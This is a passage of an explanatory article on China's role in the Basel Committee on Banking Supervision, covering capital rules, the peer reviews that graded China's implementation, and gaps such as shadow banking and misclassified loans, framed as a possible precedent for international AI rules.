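# China in the Basel Committee: what it shows about rival powers sharing technical rules, and whether the lesson carries over to AI

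## What are the Basel rules, and how did China come to help set them?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, based in Basel, Switzerland, is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees minimum safety rules for banks. It is best known for three accords on bank capital (Basel I, Basel II and Basel III), which many countries outside the Committee have also copied into national law. China joined in 2009 and put Basel III into its own regulations. In 2013 officials from other member countries compared those regulations with the Basel text and gave them the top overall grade. Relations between China and several other members, above all the United States, have since worsened. The case matters outside banking because rival powers have accepted one set of technical rules and let each other check how they wrote those rules into law. Some people who want common international rules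 for the most capable AI models point to Basel as a precedent.

### Bank capital and the capital ratio

A bank funds its loans and other assets mostly with money it owes to others, chiefly depositors. The rest is capital, which consists of the owners' stake and some kinds of long-term debt that can also absorb losses. Capital is a source of funding, not idle cash in the vault. The bank does not have to repay capital on demand, and capital takes the first losses when borrowers default. Ma (2006) says in *Who Pays China's Bank Restructuring Bill?* that shareholders should lose everything they put in before a deposit insurance fund or the treasury pays anything.

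Without regulation, a bank has reasons to operate with little capital, because its owners keep the profits from risky loans while depositors and taxpayers bear much of the loss if the bank fails. A minimum capital requirement gives the bank a buffer against losses and protects its creditors. According to the textbook chapter *A Brief History of the Basel Framework*, it also discourages excessive risk-taking, since owners with more of their own money at stake have more to lose.

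Regulators express the minimum as a ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The bank calculates the bottom of the fraction by multiplying each asset by a percentage, or weight, that reflects its riskiness and adding up the results. Suppose a bank has 12 million of shareholders' money and two kinds of asset. The weights in this example are illustrative, though most loans did have a weight of 100% under the original accord, according to IRMI's reference entry *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*.

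| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100 million | 100% | 100 million |
| Home mortgages | 100 million | 50% | 50 million |
| Total | 200 million | | 150 million |

The capital ratio is 12 ÷ 150, or 8%. If companies default on 4 million of loans that turn out to be worthless, capital drops to 8 million, risk-weighted assets to 146 million, and the ratio to about 5.5%. To get back to 8%, the bank must raise about 3.7 million of new capital or cut its company lending by almost half. If the bank had put all 200 million into company loans from the start, its ratio would have been 6% before anyone defaulted.

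A lenient regulator can help its banks without lowering the 8% minimum. It can accept weaker kinds of funding as capital, overlook losses that a bank has not yet admitted, or assign low weights to borrowers it favours. Two countries with the same 8% minimum can therefore hold their banks to quite different standards. For that reason, most of the text of the Basel accords concerns definitions and weights, and checking whether a country has adopted them is slow because it has to be done clause by clause.

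### From Basel I to Basel III

The Basel Committee traces its origins to the 1974 collapse of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany, amid serious disturbances in currency and banking markets. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Committee. Its first product, the Concordat of 1975, divided supervision of a bank's foreign branches between the home and host countries and did not deal with capital.

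Capital became the Committee's main business in the 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis made supervisors worry that the big international banks' capital was shrinking just as their risks grew. The Committee also wanted to remove a "source of competitive inequality". Capital costs banks money, so a country with a low requirement gives its banks an advantage over foreign competitors, and one that raises its requirement alone puts its banks at a disadvantage. Basel I, published in July 1988, set a common minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets, which banks had to meet by the end of 1992. In 1996 the Committee extended the accord from the risk of default to the risk of losses on traded assets, and for that purpose let banks use their own statistical models for the first time.

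Basel II followed in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation. It kept a minimum capital requirement but tied it more closely to the risk of each exposure and let banks make more use of their own models. It also added two elements, which the Committee calls pillars: supervisors had to review each bank's own assessment of how much capital it needed, and banks had to disclose enough for investors to judge them.

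Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 with too much debt and too little cash. Basel III, first published in December 2010, requires them to hold more capital of better quality. It raised the requirement for common equity, the type of capital that absorbs losses most readily, from 2% of risk-weighted assets under Basel II to 7% (Knaack 2017, *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance*). The 7% consists of a 4.5% minimum and a 2.5% buffer, and a bank that draws on the buffer must restrict its payouts. Basel III also introduced a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3% of total assets. (The bank in the example above, with 12 million against 200 million, has 6%.) New liquidity rules require enough cash to get through 30 days of stress and more stable funding over the longer term, and the largest, most interconnected banks must hold extra capital.

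In 2017 the Committee completed Basel III by revising how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. Banks' own models had produced such varied results that many outsiders had stopped believing the reported ratios. The reforms therefore include an output floor, which limits how far a bank can use its models to lower its capital requirement. The target date for the reforms was January 2023.

### How the Committee works

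The Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. All of them are central banks or bank supervisors; foreign ministries and commercial banks are not members. The Basel Committee's *Charter* sets out its procedures. Members send senior officials, typically a head of banking supervision or a deputy governor of the central bank, who should have the authority to commit their institutions. The full Committee generally meets three times a year, and specialists from the member institutions do the technical work in between. Before adopting a standard, the Committee must publish a draft and invite comments, normally for 90 days. It decides by consensus rather than by majority vote.

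The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, made up of the heads of the Committee's member institutions, oversees the Committee, endorses its major decisions and appoints its chair. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel that serves central banks, provides the secretariat, and most of the professional staff are on loan from members. The Committee also belongs to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across banking, securities and insurance. The Group of Twenty (G20), the forum of large advanced and emerging economies, provides political backing. For Basel III, the governors and heads of supervision announced the new minimums in September 2010, the G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul in November, and the Committee issued the text in December.

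Under its Charter, the Committee has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions have no legal force. The scholarly chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* points out that the Charter is not a treaty and that the Committee has no legal personality. Members commit to putting the standards into effect at home by an agreed date, each through its own rule-making process. The standards are minimums, and any member may go further. Members also undertake to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests" in the Committee's work, but this is a lot to ask of national officials, and nobody can enforce it.

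So a member that adopts a rule late, or softens it, cannot be taken to court or fined for it. Many are late. By 30 September 2026, according to the Basel Committee, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published rules covering all the standards due in January 2023, and 47% had finished putting them into effect. Members do face public scrutiny. Under the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which the Committee set up in 2011, it tracks each member's progress and publishes the results. Teams of experts also review whether a member's written rules match the Basel standards.

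These terms are mild for a government wary of foreign authority. It gives up no legal power, it can hold up a draft it dislikes, and its own regulators write the final rule. In return, it must make a public promise and be examined by its peers. A treaty with binding inspections would be stricter, and any comparison with Basel has to start from that difference.

### China's banks before 2009

China had no part in writing Basel I and would have had little use for it. Under the planned economy, the central government directed the flow of capital, and banks served as its accounting offices. In October 1979 Deng Xiaoping, a year into his economic reforms, declared that "we must turn the banks into real banks". China still had barely any such banks, according to Knaack, when the Committee published Basel I nine years later. The central bank had existed for only four years, and China did not pass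 a commercial banking law until 1995.

The big four state-owned banks held more than half of the banking system's assets, and they lent largely where officials told them to. Many of the borrowers never repaid. Ma, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, cites estimates that bad loans peaked at 40 to 50% of all lending in the late 1990s. In terms of the worked example, losses on that scale would wipe out any bank's capital several times over. The government, as owner, had to rebuild the banks almost from nothing.

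The repairs began in 1998 with special government bonds worth 270 billion yuan. The central bank lowered the share of deposits that banks had to keep with it from 13% to 8%, the four banks used the freed money to buy the bonds, and the proceeds went into their capital. In 1999 the state moved a further 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans off the banks' books. At the end of 2003 it injected foreign currency into Bank of China and China Construction Bank. *Wasteful Transfusion* (Holland and Lague, 2004) put the amount at 45 billion dollars and described it as the third rescue since 1998. Construction Bank received half, 22.5 billion dollars, according to the South China Morning Post's *CCB given 65.4b yuan fund pledge*, which also reported a little-known further subsidy to the same bank. Ma estimated in 2006 that the repairs had cost as much as 22% of a year's GDP, with more to come, and that the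 finance ministry and the central bank had borne about 85% of the cost.

Chinese officials were already using the Basel I capital ratio of 8% as a target in 1998. *Bank restructuring in China* gives raising the four banks' capital ratio to that level as the aim of that year's rescue. Knaack writes that the Chinese authorities did not engage with Basel standards until 2003, which is a little too late. They did lack a regulator responsible for making banks calculate the ratio properly and meet it.

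That regulator was the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), which took over bank supervision from the central bank in 2003. One of its first projects was a capital rule. China Daily's *Capital adequacy standards set for banks* (2003) reported that August that the CBRC would follow the 1988 accord and keep its 8% minimum, while borrowing the parts on supervision and disclosure from Basel II, which the Committee had not yet finished. The rule took effect on 1 March 2004. Zhang's *China sets stricter rules on bank capital* (2004) explained that banks now had to deduct their provisions for bad loans in full before calculating the ratio, and that loans to key state-owned enterprises lost some of their favourable risk weights. Both changes would lower reported ratios, and most Chinese banks had been below 8% even on the old, softer calculation. The CBRC gave them until January 2007 to comply.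 In the meantime it sorted banks into three classes by their capital ratios and, as China Law & Practice's *Administration of Capital Adequacy Ratios of Commercial Banks Procedures* (2004) records, could take corrective measures against the weak ones.

But well before Basel II itself took effect in the G10 countries, the CBRC announced that China would keep the 1988 rules for some years. It supported the new accord in principle, but according to China Economic Review's *China rejects new capital adequacy rules*, the authorities feared that adopting it would hurt Chinese banks in competition with foreign ones. Overseas subsidiaries would follow local rules. In 2007 the CBRC was still describing full adoption as "a gradual and long-term course". According to a footnote in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013), China's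 capital regime was still Basel I with the 1996 amendment when the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examined its banking supervision in 2010. By March 2013 six banks had applied to use their own models, but the CBRC had not yet approved any of them.

The banks had changed faster than the rules. Between 2005 and 2010 the four big state banks raised a total of $74 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. This money and the state's injections gave them plenty of capital as the global crisis approached, and they had few dealings in the securities that were about to cause Western banks heavy losses.

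### The enlargement of 2009

On 15 November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the G20 leaders held their first summit in Washington. The G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) put part of the blame on regulators in "some advanced countries" who had failed to see the risks building up. Officials from these countries wrote the world's banking rules. The leaders wanted emerging economies to have more voice in international financial bodies, to make those bodies more legitimate and effective. They demanded that the Financial Stability Forum, the forerunner of today's Financial Stability Board, expand "urgently", and they told other major standard-setting bodies to "promptly review their membership".

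Four months after the G20's call, at its meeting of 10 and 11 March 2009, the Committee decided to invite Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia, which raised the number of member countries from 13 to 20. In the announcement, Basel Committee (2009), its chairman, the Dutch central banker Nout Wellink, linked the enlargement to the G20's call and said he expected it to improve the Committee's ability to strengthen regulation worldwide. The newcomers' central bank governors and heads of supervision also joined the group that oversees the Committee, so China gained a place on both bodies. The announcement listed no conditions of entry, and nobody asked China to adopt Basel II first. By contrast, China had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 on detailed, negotiated terms.

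In the same week, the Financial Stability Forum (2009) invited every G20 country it lacked, including China. The Basel Committee (2009) did the same only after a second round in June, when it added Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, along with the financial centres of Hong Kong and Singapore. The trade-press report *Basel Committee extends membership to G-20* suggested that the Committee expanded partly to defend itself, because it did not want the G20 and the new Board to write financial rules without it. This is a journalist's interpretation, with no inside account to support it, but it fits the order of events. Whatever their motive, the old members admitted the new ones under political pressure, during a crisis that had started in the old members' own banks. China's record of compliance cannot have been the reason, because in 2009 China was still using the 1988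 accord.

China joined the Committee in time to take part in negotiating Basel III almost from the beginning. The Committee issued a first set of repairs to Basel II in July 2009 and the full Basel III text in December 2010. Knaack notes that Basel III was the first global financial standard drawn up with China taking part. He distinguishes taking part from having influence, and finds that Chinese officials neither steered the standard toward their own preferences nor resisted it.

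In *The Current State of the Financial Sector and the Regulatory Framework*, presented at a Tokyo conference in February 2011, the CBRC official Luo (2011) described China's membership of the G20, the Board and the Committee as "a commitment to working closely with the international community". On the same slide, Luo gave priority to domestic policy while China adopted the new global standards. Luo added that China was under less pressure than others to restructure its banks because it had come through the crisis in fair shape. China nevertheless moved quickly. In June 2012 the CBRC issued its Capital Rules, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved. They covered all 511 commercial banks, including small ones with no foreign business, and came into force on 1 January 2013, the start date the Committee had set. The Committee began reviewing them the same month.

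## What did the peer reviews of China examine, and what did they find?

In the 2013 review, foreign officials compared China's Capital Rules with the Basel standards and judged how much each difference mattered. They did not judge how Chinese banks applied the rules or how well the CBRC enforced them. Within those limits, the review was thorough. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) runs to more than 70 pages and lists omissions as small as a single paragraph of the Basel text.

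### From questionnaire to published report

The CBRC first completed a questionnaire on how its rules matched each part of the Basel framework. The outside team checked the answers, compared the two sets of rules itself and listed apparent deviations, refining the list as the CBRC sent clarifications. Before travelling to Beijing, the team also estimated how each deviation affected banks' capital ratios.

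Luigi Federico Signorini of the Bank of Italy led the team. Its six technical experts worked for the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the Bank of Italy, the central bank of Brazil and the financial supervisors of Germany and South Korea. In Beijing they went through the list item by item with the CBRC and met China's central bank, several commercial banks and two accounting firms. They revised their findings based on what they heard, assigned grades and gave the CBRC a chance to comment.

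A separate review team, which included officials from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the French bank supervisor and the Swedish central bank, then checked the draft. A peer review board read it next, and Signorini presented the findings to the Committee's group on implementation. The Committee published the report in September 2013, about eight months after the work began. One US official helped to examine China's rules and another checked the result, although the rules were public and nobody inspected a bank.

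The team depended on the CBRC for much of its evidence. It worked mainly from the CBRC's English translations of the rules, but compared some sections, such as those on market risk and disclosure, with the Chinese original and found the translation generally appropriate. The CBRC also supplied the bank data, usually for 12 banks with about 80% of the country's banking assets and sometimes only for the largest six. Apart from the published texts, the main independent check was the team's conversations with banks and accountants. This evidence is probably good enough for comparing rule books, but it would be a poor basis for measuring the health of the banks, which the team did not attempt.

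### The grades and the test of materiality

The team gave one of four grades to each of 14 components of the capital rules, and then to the rules as a whole. Rules are "compliant" if they satisfy all the minimum provisions and have no material differences that would worry a supervisor or give the country's international banks an advantage. They are "largely compliant" if they miss only minor provisions, with limited effect on financial stability or fair competition. They are "materially non-compliant" if they miss key provisions or could materially harm financial stability or fair competition. The lowest grade, "non-compliant", is for countries that have not adopted the rules, or whose departures from them could do severe harm. Reports since October 2025 call the second-lowest grade "partially non-compliant", a name the Basel Committee (2025) adopted to make the ranking clearer.

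Most of the judgment in the reviews went into deciding which deviations were "material". The Basel Committee's reviewers asked how much a deviation changed banks' capital ratios, or might change them within about three years. They used bank data for 20 deviations, making cautious estimates where the calculation was difficult, and relied on expert judgment for the rest. The burden of proof was on the CBRC to show that a deviation was harmless.

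Under Basel II, an overdue loan gets a risk weight of 150% if the bank has set aside less than 20% of it against loss. China's rules left this out because the CBRC relied on a separate requirement for large general provisions. The omission raised the capital ratio by an average of 0.28 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the team called it immaterial. The team also considered immaterial a missing rule on collateral, worth 2.25 basis points, and a side effect of China's higher minimum, worth just under 5 basis points at the most affected bank. The deviation that worried the team was worth about 15 basis points.

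### Which Chinese documents counted

The reviewers considered only binding rules, since a regulator could otherwise meet the Basel standard with advice that banks were free to ignore. In China this took some checking. The CBRC issues "regulations", such as the Capital Rules, and also lower-ranking "regulatory documents", such as notices and circulars, and important parts of Basel III were in the notices. The Basel Committee's team applied seven criteria to them:

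1. The document has a place in a clear and transparent legal hierarchy.
2. It is public and free to read.
3. Banks and supervisors both regard it as binding.
4. A court would generally uphold it.
5. There are precedents for enforcing it.
6. Banks know about it and understand the consequences of ignoring it, which are similar in practice to those of breaking a law.
7. Its language is clear, and it states requirements instead of offering guidance.

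The team found that the notices met every criterion. China's banking supervision law gives the CBRC power to make such rules and to act against banks that break them, and the banks and accounting firms confirmed that they treated notices as binding. The evidence on the courts was weaker. The team cited a judicial interpretation that lets judges refer to regulatory documents in administrative cases, but gave no example of a bank that had challenged a notice and lost.

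### What the team found

China's capital rules received the grade "compliant" overall and on 12 of the 14 components. The other two, disclosure and the standardised approach to credit risk, were "largely compliant". The standardised approach sets fixed risk weights for banks that do not use their own models, which in 2013 meant every bank in China.

These grades reflect rules that China amended during the review. The CBRC corrected about 90 deviations, mainly through four notices issued on 19 July 2013, the last day on which the team would take new rules into account. In its press release, *China's implementation of Basel III* (2013), the Committee acknowledged that the notices had "considerably improved" compliance.

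Some of the corrections were substantive. China limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement, but planned to lift the limit three years after the bank won approval to use them. The Committee had agreed in 2009 to keep such limits indefinitely, so the CBRC dropped the expiry date. It also told banks to deduct cross-holdings with non-bank financial firms from their capital, because two firms that buy each other's shares can both report more capital without either receiving any new money. Many other corrections had no immediate effect on banks because they concerned models that no Chinese bank yet had permission to use. No bank had even begun applying to use the most advanced method for operational risk.

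Other members have also corrected their rules during a review, which is normal in the programme. The grade reflects a country's rules after those corrections, so the list of corrections is better evidence of what the review changed. Foreign officials found dozens of faults in a rule that China's cabinet had approved, and the regulator corrected most of them within about six months. The CBRC promised to move the notices into the Capital Rules themselves in 2014 or 2015.

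China also declined to make some changes. By the Basel Committee's count, 36 deviations remained. The review team judged 29 of them immaterial and seven potentially material, meaning that they were not material at the time but could become so if circumstances changed. China was therefore graded "compliant" without having copied every provision, whatever the formal definition of the grade.

Much of this leniency reflected how simple Chinese banking was. Seven of the immaterial gaps concerned securitisation, in which a bank packages loans into securities and sells them. China had left out the rules for a type of short-term securitised debt that had hurt Western banks in the crisis, but it had no programmes issuing such debt. All the country's outstanding asset-backed securities came to about 20 billion yuan, less than 0.02% of commercial banks' assets. Any new product also needed the CBRC's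 approval, so the regulator could write the missing rules before a market appeared. The reviewers accepted the same argument for complex options and for credit derivatives that China did not permit. The same omissions would hardly have passed as immaterial in New York or London, where banks did a great deal of this business.

The team was less willing to wait for better disclosure. Chinese rules required banks to publish their total bad loans and total provisions, but not a breakdown by industry or type of borrower. Some banks published one anyway, and the team wanted a rule requiring them to continue because lending made up so much of Chinese banks' business. It also found that the required information on securitisation and deferred pay was incomplete.

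### Stricter rules, which earned no credit

China demanded more than the Basel minimum in many areas. An annex to the review, compiled with the CBRC's help, lists 17 areas in which Chinese rules were stricter or simpler than the standard. The table gives the main examples, along with the leverage ratio, which the IMF's *Detailed Assessment of Observance of Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2017) recorded later.

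| Requirement | Basel III | China |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity, minimum | 4.5% | 5% |
| Common equity, with buffer | 7% | 7.5% |
| Start of the buffer requirement | January 2016 | January 2013 |
| Risk weight of home mortgages | 35% | 50% |
| Risk weight of stakes in commercial companies | 100%, up to a limit | 1,250%, with exceptions at 400% |
| Specific-risk charge on privately traded share-index futures and options | 2% | 8% |
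| Leverage ratio | 3% | 4% |

A 1,250% risk weight multiplied by the 8% minimum capital ratio gives 100%, so a bank that buys shares in a steel company for 10 million yuan must fund the entire purchase with capital. A lower weight of 400% applied to stakes that a bank had not sought and had to sell within a legal time limit, and to investments that the State Council had specially approved for policy reasons. Most of the stakes in this group dated from the early 2000s, when banks swapped the debts of struggling state enterprises for shares. Basel would have applied the 1,250% weight to all very large stakes, so China's rule, though mostly stricter than Basel's, was looser for very large stakes that qualified for the 400% weight. The CBRC showed that no bank held stakes large enough for this difference to matter.

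This strictness did not raise China's grades. RCAP teams look for differences that could weaken banks or give them an unfair advantage, and they do not let a strict rule in one area offset a weak one in another. That policy makes sense for minimum standards, but it means the grades understate how demanding China's written rules were.

### A strict rule that became a lax one

The main reason for the "largely compliant" grade on credit risk was a rule that was slightly stricter than Basel II but could become more lenient if China's credit rating fell. When one Chinese bank lent to another for more than three months, China's rules gave the loan a fixed risk weight of 25%. Under the Basel II option that China had chosen, the weight depended on the Chinese government's credit rating, and at the time it was 20%. Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated China AA–, Moody's gave it the equivalent Aa3, and Fitch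 rated it one step lower, at A+. When three ratings lead to different weights, Basel II takes the two lowest weights and applies the higher of them, so the two ratings in the AA range gave 20%. If either S&P or Moody's cut its rating to Fitch's level, the Basel weight would rise to 50%, while the Chinese weight would stay at 25%.

For a loan of 100 million yuan from one Chinese bank to another, the figures are:

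| | China's rule | Basel at the 2013 rating | Basel after a one-step downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk-weighted amount | 25 million | 20 million | 50 million |
| Capital needed at 8% | 2 million | 1.6 million | 4 million |

Loans of this kind made up about 4.7% of the banks' total assets. The CBRC calculated, in figures the Basel Committee published, that a downgrade would add 1.29% to the six largest banks' risk-weighted assets under the Basel weights. A bank that reported a capital ratio of 12% under Chinese rules would then have a Basel ratio of 12 ÷ 1.0129, or about 11.85%, which is the gap of 15 basis points. China's fixed 20% weight for claims on public bodies other than the central government had the same flaw and would add another 3 or 4 basis points to the gap.

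The team then accounted for the likelihood of a downgrade, using S&P's record of past changes in government ratings. It put the expected effect over three years at 3 to 6 basis points for the most affected large bank, plus 1 or 2 for claims on public bodies. It therefore marked down the component but left the overall grade at "compliant". The CBRC said it was willing to revise the rule if China's rating changed significantly.

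Moody's lowered China's rating to A1, the equivalent of A+, in May 2017, and S&P cut it to A+ in September. The first cut was enough to raise the Basel weight on longer loans between Chinese banks to 50%. China's rules no longer met the standard because they kept the weight at 25%, apparently until the end of 2023. A Chinese bank therefore needed only half as much capital against such a loan as Basel II required. On the 2013 figures, this overstated the capital ratio by a little under 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to endanger a bank with a ratio of 13% but more than any other deviation the team had measured.

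No peer review recorded the change. Assessors from the IMF and the World Bank visited China in February 2017. The IMF's assessment, published that December, repeated the 2013 finding and added that the fixed weights did not currently result in lower requirements. This was correct during the visit but out of date by publication. The 2013 team had foreseen the problem. Because Chinese finance was changing so fast, it had looked only three years ahead, and it suggested a follow-up review from 2015 that would cover the fixed weights. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* lists a second capital review for Japan, in 2016, but none for China.

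China instead reported on itself, in follow-up reports published every March from 2015 to 2019. Each member's own authorities write these reports, and the Committee does not check them (Basel Committee 2017; Basel Committee 2018). The 2019 round covered members' actions up to the end of 2018, so it was the first to include a full year after Moody's cut (Basel Committee 2019). Even if the Chinese regulator had announced a correction in that round, no outsider would have confirmed it.

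### Later grades, and those of the United States and the European Union

China has since passed four more reviews. In 2016 the Committee assessed the extra requirements for global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy, in all five jurisdictions where such banks were headquartered. Its report, *Systemically important banks* (2016), rated China, the European Union, Japan, Switzerland and the United States all "compliant", so the result is weak evidence about China in particular. The Committee also described the five frameworks for domestically important banks but did not grade them, because that standard consists of broad principles.

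The 2017 review of the liquidity coverage ratio, the rule on surviving 30 days of stress, was a better test. Adam Farkas, the head of the European Banking Authority, led a team that included an expert from the United States. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2017) graded all four components "compliant". It noted three places where the Chinese text could be clearer. The only missing provisions covered services to hedge funds and similar clients, which Chinese law does not let banks offer. China's definition of liquid assets was stricter than Basel's. The rule applied to every commercial bank with assets of at least 200 billion yuan, a group of 70 banks that held around 90% of the system's assets. The minimum ratio started at 60% in 2014 and was rising by ten percentage points a year to reach 100% at the end of 2018. The 12 large banks in the sample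 already averaged 120%.

Two years later, the peer reviews examined China's rules on the net stable funding ratio, which requires steadier funding over the longer term, and on large exposures, which stop a bank from lending too much to one borrower or group. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Argentina and China* (2019) rated China "compliant" on both.

| Standard | China | United States | European Union |
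|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital | Compliant (2013) | Largely compliant (2014) | Materially non-compliant (2014), now called partially non-compliant |
| Global systemically important banks | Compliant (2016) | Compliant (2016) | Compliant (2016) |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Compliant (2017) | Compliant (2017) | Largely compliant (2017) |
| Net stable funding ratio | Compliant (2019) | Reviewed in 2023 | Reviewed in 2022 |
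| Large exposures | Compliant (2019) | Reviewed in 2023 | Reviewed in 2022 |

On capital, China did better than both powers that had dominated the Committee before it joined. The EU received a low grade partly for exempting banks from a capital charge on derivatives trades with many companies, pension funds and governments. The reviewers were willing to embarrass a founding bloc of the Committee, so they were not giving out top grades as a courtesy.

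The grades in the first row depend on how material each departure from Basel was, which depends on what a country's banks do, so they don't rank the three rule books. European and American banks held large portfolios of derivatives and securitised loans and relied heavily on their own models, so a departure in those areas affected their capital ratios. A Chinese departure in the same areas had almost no effect. China's grade fairly described its rules as they applied to its banks in 2013, but China might not have kept it if those banks' business had changed.

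### Missed deadlines

China met the deadlines for the most prominent rules. It started Basel III's capital requirements on time and brought its liquidity coverage rule into effect in March 2014, ten months before the Committee's deadline. It was often late with less prominent standards. The trade-press report *Uneven Basel rule adoption threatens regulatory arbitrage* summarised one of the Committee's lists of late adopters. Of 13 rules whose deadline had passed, China had yet to adopt eight and the United States seven, while Mexico had not started on nine.

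China's grades do not reflect these delays, because each review covers one standard, usually after the member has put it into law, and the Committee tracks delays separately. A country can therefore be rated "compliant" in every published review while it is late on more than half of the rules whose deadlines have passed. At least on the rules due at that time, China and the United States were about equally late.

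China was late again with the final Basel III reforms. Its version came into force on 1 January 2024, a year behind schedule but well ahead of the United States.

### The rules that nobody has reviewed yet

The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which took over banking regulation in 2023, issued that version late in the same year to replace the Capital Rules of 2012. The new rules sort commercial banks into three tiers, mainly by size. The top tier follows the full Basel treatment, and the smaller banks below it use simpler calculations. The final Basel III reforms no longer let regulators base a bank's risk weight on its government's rating, and China now grades borrowing banks by their own soundness. Loans of more than three months now have a risk weight of 30% or 40% if the borrowing bank is sound, up from 25%, and 150% if it is among the weakest. On paper, this removes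 the fault that the 2013 team found. No outside team has compared the new text with the standard, so it is unclear whether the rest of it matches.

The Basel Committee has started a new round of reviews, with separate reviews of the leverage ratio and the revised calculation of risk-weighted assets. It published the first leverage ratio reports in October 2026, on members including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. China's is due in the second quarter of 2027, in the same batch as those of the United States, the European Union and Indonesia. China will get no credit for setting its minimum ratio at 4%, which is higher than Basel requires. If past practice is a guide, the reviewers will check whether Chinese rules count everything that Basel counts as an exposure, including commitments that are not on a bank's balance sheet.

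The Committee's larger review, of risk-weighted assets, is still to come. The Committee expects to publish it for the United States and the European Union in the second quarter of 2029, and for China, Argentina, Brazil and India in the fourth quarter. By then China's new rules will have been in force for almost six years. Until that review is published, the only peer-reviewed grade for China's risk-based capital rules will be the one from September 2013, which covers rules that China has since replaced.

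## Do the good grades show how Chinese banks behave in practice?

The good grades show only a little about how Chinese banks behave in practice. The peer reviewers compared written rules, and a bank can hide its losses even under excellent rules. Bank failures, figures on lending outside the banks, and outside assessments of Chinese supervision are better evidence. They suggest that the largest banks hold substantial capital, many banks are slow to admit losses, and some small banks have published false ratios.

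### What the 2013 reviewers did not examine

According to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013), the 2013 team did not evaluate the CBRC's enforcement, the health of the banking system, how much capital individual banks had, whether they classified their loans properly, or how they calculated their capital ratios. The report gives an average capital ratio of 13% for the end of 2012 and bad loans of only 0.95% of all lending, but the team had not tested either figure.

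The review also left out some institutions and products. The Capital Rules do not apply to China's three policy banks, which lend for purposes the government chooses and take no deposits. The finance ministry owns these banks and covers their losses. When the Basel Committee's team reviewed the rules on securitisation, it left out wealth management products, which banks sold to savers as an alternative to deposits. The CBRC had explained that these products did not count as securitisations because banks did not slice them into layers of risk or promise them emergency cash.

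The third gap was that many Chinese commercial banks belonged to diversified financial groups that the CBRC did not supervise directly. The Basel standards set no clear test for such groups and members treat them differently, so the team gave no verdict. It did note two safeguards. Anyone who wanted 5% or more of a bank's shares needed the CBRC's approval, and the CBRC limited how much a bank could lend to its shareholders. The group that controlled Baoshang Bank, a lender in Inner Mongolia, was already getting round both safeguards.

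### The charge of mock compliance

In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied East Asia after the 1997 financial crisis. He found that governments there, under pressure to adopt international financial standards, often adopted them on paper while practice remained quite different. He called this "mock compliance". The regulator might go easy on banks that broke the rules, other parts of the state might obstruct the regulator, or the banks might evade the rules. He expected mock compliance where real compliance would cost domestic firms a lot and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

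Bank capital is hard for outsiders to check because, although the capital rules are public, judging whether loans are good requires access to the loan files. Real compliance was also harder for some Chinese banks than for others. The big state banks had plenty of capital when Basel III arrived, whereas an accurate count of bad loans could ruin a weak local bank. By Walter's reasoning, mock compliance is therefore more likely among China's small banks than its large ones.

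The political economist Andreas Nölke made this charge against China in 2015. By Knaack's summary, he argued that mock implementation of Basel III served to appease officials who wanted banks to keep lending to support local growth. Knaack replied in 2017 that the argument rested "more on suspicion than evidence". That objection was reasonable at the time, because the worst evidence had not yet come out.

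### Lending outside the banks' balance sheets

Banks can avoid capital requirements by moving loans off their balance sheets. In 2013 China still capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. A bank could offer savers a better return by selling them a wealth management product and passing the money, sometimes through a trust company, to a business that wanted to borrow. If the bank had lent a company 100 million yuan directly, it would have needed at least 8 million yuan of capital. A loan made through the product stayed off the bank's balance sheet and required no capital.

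Savers often assumed the bank would repay them even if the borrower defaulted. A bank that did so to protect its reputation would take a loss on a loan it had held no capital against.

This kind of credit, often called shadow banking, grew quickly just as China was adopting Basel III. Knaack cites central bank data showing that it rose from 23% of new credit in 2012 to 30% in 2013 (about 5.2 trillion of 17.3 trillion yuan). He points out that this broke no Basel rule, because Basel III covers only the formal banking sector. A regulator could have applied every Basel standard faithfully while nearly a third of new credit fell outside them. Strict rules may even have encouraged shadow banking, since higher capital requirements give banks and borrowers more reason to do business outside the formal sector.

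China later dealt with much of this itself. In 2017 the IMF said banks were at the core of a highly interconnected financial system whose other parts had grown even faster. A 2018 reform brought different investment products under similar rules and targeted the implicit guarantees. According to the IMF's *People’s Republic of China Financial Sector Assessment Program Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025), assets under management outside the banks' own balance sheets fell from 130% of GDP in 2017 to 95%. This measure is broader than Knaack's because it includes ordinary investment funds, but the IMF credited the reform with weakening the links between these products and the banks. It also warned that trust companies and wealth management products had come under strain again.

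### Loans that banks do not call bad

Misclassified loans can distort the capital ratio more directly. Chinese banks sort their loans into five grades, and the bottom three count as non-performing, or bad. A bank has to set money aside for expected losses on bad loans, and these provisions reduce its capital. If it keeps a failing loan in a healthy grade, it can put off the provision and report more capital than it has.

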